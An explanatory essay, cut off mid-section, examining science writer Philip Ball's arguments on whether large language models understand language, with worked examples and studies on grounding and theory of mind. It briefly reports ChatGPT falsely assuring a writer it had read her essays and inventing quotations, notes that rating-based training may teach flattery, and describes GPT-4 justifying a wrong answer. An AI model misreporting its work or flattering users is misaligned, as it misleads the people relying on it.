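# Philip Ball on whether large language models understand

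## Who is Philip Ball, and what did he think a mind was before ChatGPT?

Philip Ball is a British science writer who has been asking since 2022 whether large language models understand the language they produce. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a web of simple computing units with adjustable connections. Its developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and act. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the public. Ball has taken something from both sides of the debate about them. Some researchers think the models understand what they write. Critics call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

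He studied chemistry at Oxford, took a doctorate in physics at Bristol, worked for more than twenty years as an editor at the journal *Nature*, and has written over 25 books, on subjects as far apart as water and quantum mechanics. He comes to AI as a reporter. He does not build these systems or run experiments on them; he reads the people who do, interviews some of them, and judges between them. His main essays and columns on the subject, each with its thesis in brief, are these:

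- 18 June 2022, *New Statesman*, *The dangerous fallacy of sentient AI*: Google's chatbot system LaMDA is not sentient and only works out which words to put in which order.
- 17 January 2023, *Nautilus*, *ChatGPT Is a Mirror of Our Times*: a language model has no wish to communicate, and its dull prose reminds us what writing is for.
- Summer 2023, *Prospect*, *Can machines think?* (in the print issue, *Can it think?*): LLMs may be a new kind of mind, and we should stop using the human mind to measure them.
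- 11 December 2024, *Nautilus*, *AI Is the Black Mirror*: we should follow the philosopher Shannon Vallor and think of AI as a mirror, since it is no mind.
- Summer 2026, *The New World*, *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn’t conscious*: we have no good reason to expect today's LLMs to become conscious by getting bigger.
- 11 November 2026, *The New World*, *Will AI kill off the mathematician?*: AI now finds proofs so easily that the scarce skill is making sense of them.
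- 30 November 2026, *Marginalia Review of Books*, *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*: the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, is a milestone, but interpreting proofs remains a human job.

### The Book of Minds

Much of the thinking behind these pieces goes back to *The Book of Minds* (2022), which Ball finished before ChatGPT existed. Its second chapter is called "The Space of Possible Minds", a phrase Ball takes from Aaron Sloman, one of the founders of cognitive science at the University of Sussex. Sloman argued in 1984 for a concept of mind broad enough to include animals and organisms of all kinds. In this picture, each mind is a point in a space with many dimensions, such as memory, planning ahead, a sense of self, and the ability to work out what somebody else knows and wants (which psychologists call a theory of mind). The bees, bowerbirds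 and bonobos in the book sit at different points, as do humans.

This picture makes it hard to rank minds. If one animal has a better memory and another is better at reading its companions, ranking them requires deciding how much each ability counts. People tend to give the most weight to whatever humans are good at, which Ball refuses to do. He later explained in Prospect that human abilities are a "somewhat arbitrary collection", which evolution refined to suit our species' niche. A reviewer for The Spectator took much the same message from the book, that we should explore the space without putting the human mind at its centre. In the *Metascience* review *All manner of mind*, Francescotti (2023) adds that Ball sometimes prefers the word "mindedness" because he thinks having a mind is a matter of degree. Francescotti also notes that Ball seems to agree with Sloman in rejecting any single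 great division between things with minds and things without.

Ball's working definition limits the space of possible minds to entities with felt experience. For anything with a mind, he writes, "there must be something it is like to be that entity". A dog with a thorn in its paw presumably feels something, while a thermostat presumably does not, although both react to their surroundings.

Machines do badly on this test. Ball writes that "every robot and computer ever built (on this planet) is mindless", and he suspects that no genuine mind will be like today's computers. Part of his argument is that living things evolved with aims of their own, whereas people build a machine to perform a task. He concludes that "meaning exists for us and not for machines". He allows that some future machine might have a mind, and he worries that his doubts about machines may repeat the bias against animal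 minds that he deplored in earlier chapters.

The worry seems justified. Combined with his definition, Ball's claim about machines amounts to this argument:

1. An entity has a mind only if there is something it is like to be that entity.
2. There is nothing it is like to be any machine built so far.
3. Therefore, no machine built so far has a mind.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether premise 2 is true. Ball describes at length how brains and computers differ, but Francescotti rightly objects that these differences don't show that computers are mindless. A difference counts against machine experience only if experience depends on it, and no agreed theory of consciousness identifies those differences. The point about goals has a similar gap. Why should things mean something only to a being whose aims came from evolution, and not to one whose aims came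 from an engineer? Ball may have an answer, but Francescotti finds too little support for the claim in the book.

Francescotti also objects to the definition itself. Intelligence, imagination, memory, forward thinking and theory of mind are all mental, yet arguably each could occur without any felt quality. Ball accepts that some mental processes are not conscious. Francescotti grants that this is not an outright contradiction, since minds could vary enormously and still all have to be capable of experience. But a machine that remembered, planned and kept track of other people's beliefs, and felt nothing, would have no place in the space of possible minds, however well it did these things. Sloman's picture was supposed to avoid a single great dividing line, and the definition puts one back. This hardly matters for bees, but it matters a good deal for LLMs, because their abilities are on display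 and their experience is in doubt.

### How a model predicts the next word

An LLM's basic training task is next-token prediction, which means giving a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word (a "token"). Given the unfinished sentence "She put the kettle on and made some", the model turns the words into numbers, passes them through its network, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but suppose this one has only three, with scores of 3, 1 and 0. To get probabilities, the program raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which here is 23.80.

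| Candidate | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 3 | 20.09 | 0.84 |
| coffee | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 |
| soup | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The program then picks a token, often by a random draw in which "tea" has an 84% chance of being chosen. It adds the token to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text, producing a page of prose one token at a time.

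The scores depend on the network's weights, which are the adjustable strengths of its connections. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the predictions. During training, the program gives the network a stretch of real text and compares its prediction with the word that actually came next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that word. If the word was "coffee", the penalty is about 2.17, compared with only 0.17 if it was "tea". The program uses calculus to work out which way a small change in each weight would reduce the penalty, then nudges all the weights accordingly. After training on the "coffee" example, the network gives "coffee" a slightly higher probability the next time a similar sentence comes along. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They don't enter any rules of grammar or facts by hand,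 so whatever the weights end up encoding is there because it helped with prediction.

Ball's descriptions of how LLMs use data are a little loose. In Prospect he describes them as "scanning vast banks of online data" to respond, and in Nautilus he writes that ChatGPT mines the available database for correlations. That is roughly right for training, but a model without a search tool has no database to scan when it answers a question. It has only its weights, which were shaped by the training text but are not a copy of it.

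The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Ball often quotes, called LaMDA "little more than autocomplete on steroids", and The Point repeated the remark in its account of the affair. The phrase describes only part of how developers make the models of 2026. They follow the prediction stage with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, people or an automatic checker grade them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the well-graded ones more probable. The model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, but the probabilities now favour whatever earned good grades instead of estimating how a piece of text from the internet would continue. In mathematics the grader can be a proof checker such as Lean, which Ball reports passed the Riemann proof. A proof checker will reject a faulty step however natural it sounds.

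Current models also use tools to search the web and run code, and they read the results before continuing. One interviewee told Scientific American that an agent is a chatbot with some autonomy. Much of what an agent "predicts" is its own next action. This doesn't settle whether a model understands anything, but it does make "it only predicts the next word" a weaker premise than it was in 2022, when Ball first relied on it.

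### Understanding, intelligence and consciousness

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, announced that LaMDA was sentient. He had talked with it and found its answers convincingly human. Ball thought the claim absurd, and much of his reply was that such systems have "no semantic understanding": they register which words tend to go together and know nothing about what the words mean. So Lemoine went from fluent conversation to consciousness, and Ball answered a claim about consciousness largely with a point about understanding. Neither step is safe. A newborn baby understands no words at all and presumably feels hunger. And nothing in logic forbids a system that uses every word correctly and feels nothing. (Ball does have a separate argument about sentience in the same essay, which is that brains and neural networks differ in architecture and in how they learn, and that most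 current ideas about consciousness give no reason to expect it to appear once the circuits are big enough.)

There are really three questions here, and the evidence that bears on one may be useless for another.

Whether a model *understands* is a question about meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, ask whether LLMs understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike sense. One can test for understanding by examining the inferences a model draws, though people disagree about how much such tests can show. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?* that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". If he is right, understanding is nothing more than passing every possible test, though a model that passed them all might still have no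 experience.

*Intelligence* concerns what a system can do, and over how wide a range of tasks. It comes in degrees and is the easiest of the three to measure. A chess program's intelligence is very narrow. At the other end is artificial general intelligence. Ball reports in Prospect that some people define it as the ability to perform any cognitive task that humans can, at least as well as we can. He dislikes this target because it makes a goal out of one species' particular mix of abilities.

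Ball's definition of mind requires *consciousness*, the felt side of experience, which is also the hardest to test from outside. Ball cites the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging machines by their conversation, for the point that one could be certain of what goes on inside a machine mind only by being that machine. The same is true of other people, and Ball regards "you just don't know" as a flimsy argument for machine sentience.

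He came back to this third question in the summer of 2026, after Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop the methods behind LLMs, said in an interview that AI had become conscious. The disagreement, as Ball presents it, is about functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how the parts of a brain are organised and not on what they are made of. If functionalism is true and engineers can reproduce the brain's organisation in silicon, there is no reason to think the resulting machine could not be conscious. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at Sussex who wrote the prize-winning essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, defends a rival view called biological naturalism. He argues that it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to separate what a brain does from what it is. Living systems work constantly to keep themselves alive, and Seth suspects that this matters to experience.

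Ball is inclined to agree with Seth, but he passes on a caveat from another neuroscientist, Kevin Mitchell. Neurons and silicon devices differ in countless details, and it is unclear whether all of them matter or, if not, which ones do. Premise 2 left the same question open four years earlier, and Ball now says openly that nobody has answered it.

A year after *The Book of Minds*, Ball was using the word "mind" more loosely. He wrote in Prospect that we "needn't get hung up on" whether LLMs are conscious, and ended by saying that we do not know what kinds of mind they have. By the book's definition, a system that isn't conscious has no mind. He may have given up that definition, or he may just have been using the word for anything with cognitive abilities of its own; he doesn't say. The looser sense is more useful for LLMs, since it lets us ask whether a model knows what "kettle" means without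 first solving the problem of consciousness.

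## Can a system that predicts words know what they mean?

Ball has given three reasons to think that a language model doesn't know what words mean. He never lists them together, so the names used for them here are not his.

- **Correlation:** the model registers which words occur together, and nothing more.
- **Communication:** language carries thoughts from one mind to another, and the model has no audience and nothing it wants to convey.
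- **Experience:** some words name things that one has to live through in order to understand them.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that critics often combine objections of this sort into the broad claim that models lack understanding. Each objection needs a separate test, because answering one may not answer the others.

### Correlation

Ball explains in Nautilus that a love sonnet by ChatGPT will probably contain "forever", "heart" and "embrace", and probably not "screwdriver", because the program looks for words that tend to go with those in the prompt. He writes that "the algorithm has no sense that 'love' and 'embrace' are semantically related."

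A toy example shows why this is the wrong thing to deny. Suppose we count how often three words turn up near "heart", "forever" and "toolbox" in a small collection of texts. (The numbers are invented.)

| Word | near "heart" | near "forever" | near "toolbox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| embrace | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| screwdriver | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, which we can picture as an arrow in three-dimensional space. The cosine similarity of two arrows measures how nearly they point the same way. We calculate it by multiplying the matching entries, adding the products, and dividing by the product of the arrows' lengths. With counts like these, 1 means the same direction and 0 means no shared contexts.

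For "love" and "embrace", the sum is 8×6 + 6×5 + 0×1 = 78. The lengths are 10 and about 7.87, so the similarity is 78/78.7, or about 0.99. For "love" and "screwdriver", the sum is only 6, the lengths are 10 and about 9.06, and the similarity is about 0.07. Nobody has told the program what these words mean, yet by this measure "love" is much closer to "embrace" than to "screwdriver".

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, trace the idea to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954, and quote a 1965 hypothesis that the closer words are in meaning, the more contexts they share. During training, an LLM learns a long list of numbers for each token rather than keeping a table of counts. Its later layers adjust the list to suit the sentence, so "embrace" gets different numbers in a poem and in a business plan. But words that people use in similar ways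 still tend to get similar lists, since that helps with prediction. Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that such systems cannot learn meaning ("NLU" is natural language understanding), but even they accept that word vectors pick up similarity of meaning.

They call it a weak reflection of meaning, and it is certainly crude. "Hot" and "cold" appear in much the same contexts, so they end up close together despite being opposites. Word counts also don't match the world, because people rarely bother to write that a dog has four legs.

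The version in Prospect has a different fault. Ball says there that ChatGPT "merely spots" that its reply correlates well, in the training corpus, with the words the user typed, but the user's exact message usually isn't in the corpus. Suppose a writer has ten sensible choices for each word of a twenty-word message. The message could then take 10²⁰ forms, and a training text of ten trillion tokens could contain at most one in ten million of them. The model computes its reply from its weights, and they can produce a sensible one only if they hold patterns that also apply to sentences nobody has written before.

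Ball asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about a screwdriver and got the line "You are the screw that keeps me firmly braced". He doubts that any human sonnet ever contained it, and he was impressed that one can see its point. Matching strings wouldn't have produced the line, which works because a screw and a lover can both hold something steady.

Part of the argument survives, though. Imagine replacing each word in the training text with its own nonsense word throughout, so that "love" becomes "blick" and "embrace" becomes "dax". Every count and every cosine would stay the same. A model trained on this text would predict just as well, and it would put "blick" close to "dax". But the statistics only relate words to one another. They don't connect "blick" to love, or any other word to anything in the world. The missing connection is called grounding, and it is probably what Ball had in mind.

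### The octopus

Bender and Koller turn this worry into an argument. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, meaning something a speaker can use *e* to get across. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form (the marks or sounds themselves) receives expressions and nothing else.
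3. Therefore, such a system cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate their point with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is superb at statistics and learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

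The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about similar messages, and A is satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A begs for advice on making a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no idea what she is talking about. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

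There are two claims in this story. One is that the octopus would eventually give itself away, and as a forecast about LLMs it has aged badly, since today's chatbots answer questions about bears and sticks quite sensibly. Bender and Koller thought that a system without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They allowed that the octopus might generalise a little, by treating words from similar contexts as interchangeable, but they didn't expect this to get it through an emergency. (In fairness to the octopus, it had only two people's chatter to learn from.)

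The other claim is that the octopus wouldn't understand even if it never made a mistake. No performance could refute this, and Bender and Koller come close to saying so. They admit that highly accurate translation by systems trained on unpaired texts would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggest it might only show that translation doesn't require understanding, a reply that could be given after any success. The claim may still be true, but the only argument for it is then the step from 2 to 3.

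That step needs a further premise, which is that expressions carry no usable information about what lies outside language. Durt and colleagues deny it. Wittgenstein held that for a large class of cases we can explain a word's meaning as its use, and Bender and Koller reply that he meant use in the real world, among real people. Durt and colleagues agree, but add that real-world use leaves traces in what people write. A model of the text therefore captures part of meaning, in a limited and distorted way. (They don't think this amounts to understanding.)

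Bender and Koller partly concede the point for computer code. They say that a model trained only on Java programs could not learn to execute one. Colleagues pointed out that collections of Java code include unit tests, which specify what output a given input should produce. Bender and Koller accept that a learner able to recognise the tests could conceivably learn what Java means, and they count this as partial grounding. But English text also contains many examples of this kind, such as worked sums with their answers and repair manuals that describe what should happen when you turn a screw.

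### Communication

The Nautilus essay begins with teachers who worry that pupils will get ChatGPT to write their essays, then discusses what writing is for. Ball argues that the templates pupils learn exist because they help readers, not because they are laws of literature. Moving a single word can sometimes make a muddled sentence clear. Writers therefore need empathy, the ability to take the reader's point of view. Shakespeare, for example, inverts his word order to make us pause, and novelists decide when to reveal information.

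Ball takes his theory of language from the linguist Daniel Dor, who thinks language arose for "the instruction of the imagination", which lets one person put the contents of their mind into another's. Ball says an LLM has no communicative goal and no notion of an audience, so its prose can't show us what language was invented to do.

This is very close to the critics' reasoning. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, write that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it and no model of the reader's state of mind. They think we find such text coherent only because we can't help interpreting it. Ball dates the paper to 2020. They presented it in March 2021, but Bender's page of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, lists stories from December 2020, when Timnit Gebru's departure from Google made it famous. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*,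 still maintains that chatbots only manipulate linguistic form and that their readers imagine "a mind that isn't there".

If a chatbot never intends to tell anyone anything, its sentences may be meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that they are in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They hold that an output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it, and that LLMs can't plausibly have those intentions.

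Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack such intentions but reject the conclusion. When Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they argue, the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true, whether or not Claude means anything by it. They distinguish what a sentence means from what a speaker means, and use an example to show that the two can differ even for people. A doctor types "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a test at four and can fairly say that she followed his instructions, although he never meant to give her any.

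The example doesn't prove quite enough, because the doctor did intend to say something in English to somebody. A defender of Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that a system with no intentions at all is a different case. Stone and Stojnić have another argument that is harder to escape. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its replies included assurances that it had read every word, and quotations of lines she had never written. We can call those statements false only if we take the sentences to mean what they ordinarily mean, because a meaningless string can't be false. Ball also relies on ordinary meaning in Nautilus when he complains that ChatGPT understated his age by two years and gave him a career in the pharmaceutical industry that he never had.

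None of this refutes Ball, who says only that the model has no communicative goal, but it does limit what follows from his claim. Somebody absorbed in a novel understands it without trying to tell anyone anything, so understanding doesn't require wanting to communicate. The communication argument therefore bears on whether a chatbot *means* what it writes and on why its prose is dull, but much less on whether the model understood the question.

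### Experience

In Prospect, Ball says we can't understand love, illness and warmth through language alone, because they "must be experienced". He writes that knowing how "love" functions in texts is different from knowing what it means to be in love.

Ball argues that understanding requires feeling, a claim Bender and Koller don't make. The octopus in their thought experiment fails because it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. With a camera and some labelled pictures, it would do better whether or not it felt anything, but a camera wouldn't supply the feeling that Ball's argument requires.

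The obvious objection is that people understand words for things they have never experienced. An oncologist who has never had leukaemia understands the word better than most of her patients do. Nobody has experienced the Big Bang or being dead. A twelve-year-old who has never been in love can follow *Romeo and Juliet* and will notice if you use the word "love" wrongly. The child doesn't know how being in love feels. Knowing that takes experience, but it seems too much to ask of everyone who uses the word.

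Ball could answer that these people build on related experience. The oncologist has had flu, and the child loves her parents. A theory from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who posed the "symbol grounding problem" in 1990, makes this answer precise. In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and action, from indirect grounding, through words. Someone shipwrecked on an island where only mushrooms grow must find out by trial and error which ones are safe, unless a companion who already knows tells her what to look for. The description helps her only if she knows what its words refer to. Words can therefore ground other words, as long as some of them are directly connected to things.

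To find how many words need direct grounding, Harnad's 2024 preprint of the same article treats a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps to define, and looks for the smallest set of words from which all the rest can be defined. That set has about 1,000 words. (There are many such sets, and Harnad warns that children don't learn a language by starting from one.) An LLM has direct grounding for none of the thousand, so in his view it has no grounding at all, and its words are "parasitic" on the people who wrote its training text. Yet it can tell the castaway which mushrooms to avoid. If Harnad is right, text carries almost everything that a reader with the basic vocabulary needs, but the meaning of all the other words depends on the small part it leaves out.

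Some words seem to depend little on the senses for their meaning. "Tuesday" is the day after Monday and the day before Wednesday, and there is little more to it. "Nephew" and "checkmate" are similar. Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning lies at least partly in its relations to other words and in the inferences it allows, all of which text can carry. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this view as a basis for saying that chatbot output has literal meaning. *Understanding AI* (2024) takes the more generous position that LLMs already understand language "at least in an elementary sense", partly because large bodies of text mirror the world.

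The relational view is convincing for "nephew" but much less so for "warmth". A model can learn that warmth lies between coolness and heat, that fires give it off and that people want it in winter, and still lack the feeling. So the argument from experience is strong for a small group of words, which doesn't include "kettle", and Ball chose his examples from that group.

Even the word "warmth" raises a difficulty for Ball. A robot that found the warm spots in a room and kept its hand off the stove would have grounding for the word but might feel nothing. Harnad distinguishes grounding from feeling. He thinks ChatGPT lacks both, and admits that we have no idea why grounding without feeling wouldn't be enough. Ball requires feeling, so for him whether an LLM understands "warmth" depends on whether it is conscious. But in the same essay he tells us not to get hung up on consciousness, and he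 can't set it aside while also making it a condition of understanding.

### Images, ratings and tools

Bender and Koller aimed their argument at systems trained only to predict strings, and most chatbots no longer fit that description. Many now take pictures as input, and their developers train them on images paired with words. One test in *Climbing towards NLU* was to show a photograph to a model that had never seen text and pictures together, and ask how many of the dogs were jumping. Bender and Koller acknowledge that the test was unfair, because nothing in the training data linked the words to the photographs. Paired data provides that link, and they allow that a system trained on it could conceivably learn some meaning.

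Researchers disagree about how much pictures or sound would help an LLM understand words. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree and assumes, without having measured it, that adding them gives only a shallow kind. Harnad would want a system that acts on things as well as receiving pictures of them. Pictures surely help a great deal with "coconut", but they help much less with "love", which a person could learn little about from photographs of couples alone.

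Reinforcement learning from human ratings changes the communication argument. Bender, Gebru and colleagues supported their view by saying that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". By the time Ball wrote about ChatGPT in Nautilus, its training included people's judgements of its replies, so it did have an audience of a kind. But Stone and Stojnić point out that the ratings reflect what paid raters prefer on average, not what the current user believes or has understood. A system trained this way may learn to flatter. Such training teaches the system something about readers, but doesn't necessarily give it an intention to communicate with them.

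Tools probably matter more. Bender and Koller's Java model had only the text of programs, whereas a coding agent of 2026 writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. When developers also train it on whether the program worked, it learns by trial and error, much as the castaway learns about mushrooms. People don't have to feel a file to know what one is, so it is hard to say what further connection to the world the critics could ask for with words such as "file", "loop" and "crash".

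## Do world models and emergent abilities show understanding?

Ball thinks some of what looks like knowledge of language is really knowledge of the world. His example in Prospect is the sentence "Alice visited her mother because she was ill". Grammar leaves open who was ill, but we take "she" to be the mother, because people visit their mothers when their mothers are ill and tend not to when they are ill themselves. If we replace "mother" with "doctor", we take "she" to be Alice.

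Researchers call sentences like this Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Older AI systems often failed on them. Ball acknowledges that LLMs handle them well, and some people conclude that the models produce their answers using a world model, an internal representation of how things are and behave.

Ball replies that we don't know how much a system of this size could imitate through "the mindless identification of statistical correlations". He noted in a post of April 2023 that Mitchell and Krakauer had asked much the same question. He adds that tests made for people rest on the assumption that the test-taker reasons at least roughly as people do. An LLM may reach the right answer by a shortcut, which could be almost impossible to spot among billions of parameters. A follow-up question, such as whether sick people visit their mothers, wouldn't settle the matter either,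 because the model would probably give a sensible answer to that too.

Winograd schemas show that the worry is reasonable. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can choose the lions just because "lions" and "predators" often occur together. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi and colleagues built a set of about 44,000 problems and filtered out many such giveaways. The best programs of the time scored around 90% on the older schemas but at most 79% on the new ones, while people scored 94%. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on the new ones. So the earlier programs had relied partly on the shortcut, and later models regained much of the lost accuracy without it.

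We can set out Ball's argument like this:

1. A test made for people shows understanding only if whoever takes it reaches the answers in something like the human way.
2. An LLM may reach them in some other way.
3. Therefore, an LLM's correct answers don't show that it understands.

Premise 2 is surely true, but premise 1 requires too much. A pocket calculator doesn't add the way a child does, but it can add any two numbers that fit on its display. A shortcut is worse than an unfamiliar method because it works on the test but fails elsewhere, like always choosing the longest option in a multiple-choice exam. Ball, of all people, shouldn't want to say that only humanlike thinking counts, so he needs evidence that LLMs take shortcuts in this narrower sense.

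### GPT-4 and the unicorn

The study Ball had most in mind was *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft released in March 2023 after months with an early version of GPT-4. They tested it on mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), one task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 produced a plausible plan. The team defined artificial general intelligence as broad ability at or above human level, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and wrote that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of it. They also thought its answers to some tests were what one would expect from something with a theory of mind.

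Ball finds many of the tasks "more like parlour tricks than demonstrations of understanding". He singles out a proof, in the style of Shakespeare, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This is weak evidence of mathematical understanding, because the proof is over two thousand years old and the training text must have contained it many times, along with all of Shakespeare. But Ball gives a different reason, that such feats "don't go beyond manipulating symbols", which would also rule out any human mathematician's written proof as evidence of understanding.

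GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn is harder to dismiss. In an interview for Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck recalled asking the model to draw one in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. He was fairly sure nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online. GPT-4 drew a crude one with the right parts, and when the team deleted the horn from a version of the code, the model put a horn back on the head. Bubeck concluded that it "really understands what is a unicorn". At the least, GPT-4 had connected words about an animal's body to positions on a page.

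He was also frank about GPT-4's failures. When given a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and told to change one digit to alter the result in a certain way, the model guessed wrong and then produced a justification for its answer. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in the Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), thought the paper showed interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims".

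Bubeck shared part of Ball's worry about tests. GPT-4 outscored every human user on a site's mock Amazon coding interview, but he called it misleading to say that Amazon could therefore hire it. Interviewers take for granted that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, so they don't test for it. He also couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen the standard test questions, since it could reproduce a code that the makers of one large test collection had hidden in their files to detect such exposure. For a clean test he wanted new mathematics, such as a hypothetical GPT-5 proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean. In "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof that a mathematician at Anthropic had found with a different model, Claude.

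### Popcorn, chocolate and false beliefs

Psychologists often test for a theory of mind with false-belief stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. The person being tested has to say what Sam believes is in the bag. The right answer is chocolate, and to give it they have to set aside their own knowledge that the bag contains popcorn.

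Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, found that GPT-3.5 passed theory-of-mind tests and suggested that a theory of mind might have emerged in it. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, slightly changed the stories used in these tests and measured the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of".

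| Version of the story | Right answer | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |

When the transparent-bag story ended with what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn, but an accidental extra space in the prompt made it favour chocolate again. Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a good average. If a machine correctly answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, we conclude that it probably memorised the small ones, rather than giving it 99% for multiplication.

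Earlier models did take that shortcut, but newer ones mostly don't. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, in case the models had seen his, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. The models handled most of them well, except for stories in which somebody moves an object between see-through containers, or from the top of one container to the top of another. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, the flower should be in plain view. Claude's summary of its reasoning described this as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

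Sceptics will see this as a familiar answer to a familiar story. The researchers prefer the explanation that one has to picture the room to realise that Adu can see the flower. Both explanations could be true. It would help to know how people do on the same stories, since some people might also say that Adu would glance at the chest first.

Harder tests nest one belief inside another, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is just where the cake is. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked an older set of such four-layer questions and found that only 2.5% needed a separate event to settle each layer. They then wrote new questions that all met this requirement. When answering these directly, four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% with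 one layer and 20.0% with four.

People also did badly on the four-layer questions, though they couldn't reread the stories. They got 41.7% right when a simpler question would have led to the same answer, and 6.7% right when it wouldn't. So people take shortcuts too, but nobody infers from this that they lack a theory of mind. Ball contrasts a machine that may cheat with a human who reasons properly, and that contrast is hard to find on these questions.

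A model can also identify a character's belief but fail to use it to predict what the character will do. Suppose Mary carries a sealed can of crisps to the till, and the crisps have gone mouldy. She doesn't know about the mould, so she will pay. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on stories of this type. It correctly identified what the characters knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy at predicting actions to 63.2%, so much of its difficulty was in applying what it could already state.

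Larger models can do more than answer questions about beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) had models move people and objects between rooms so that a character would end up with a particular belief, often a false one. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and beat the 40 human participants, though its results varied more across settings. Of 440 false-belief tasks, GPT-5 failed 90 when it had to act and 102 when it had to answer questions about a matching story. It failed 28 tasks both ways, compared with about 21 expected if the two kinds of failure were unrelated. A single underlying skill should have produced a larger overlap. Slater and colleagues say shortcuts remain a possible explanation.

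### Two meanings of "emergent"

Ball considers whether an LLM might have "some emergent knowledge-like capabilities". He means that something like knowledge might arise in a large enough system without anyone building it in.

AI researchers often use "emergent" in a narrower sense. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Scores stay near chance as models grow, then rise sharply. Versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no three-digit sums right until they reached 13 billion parameters.

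Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

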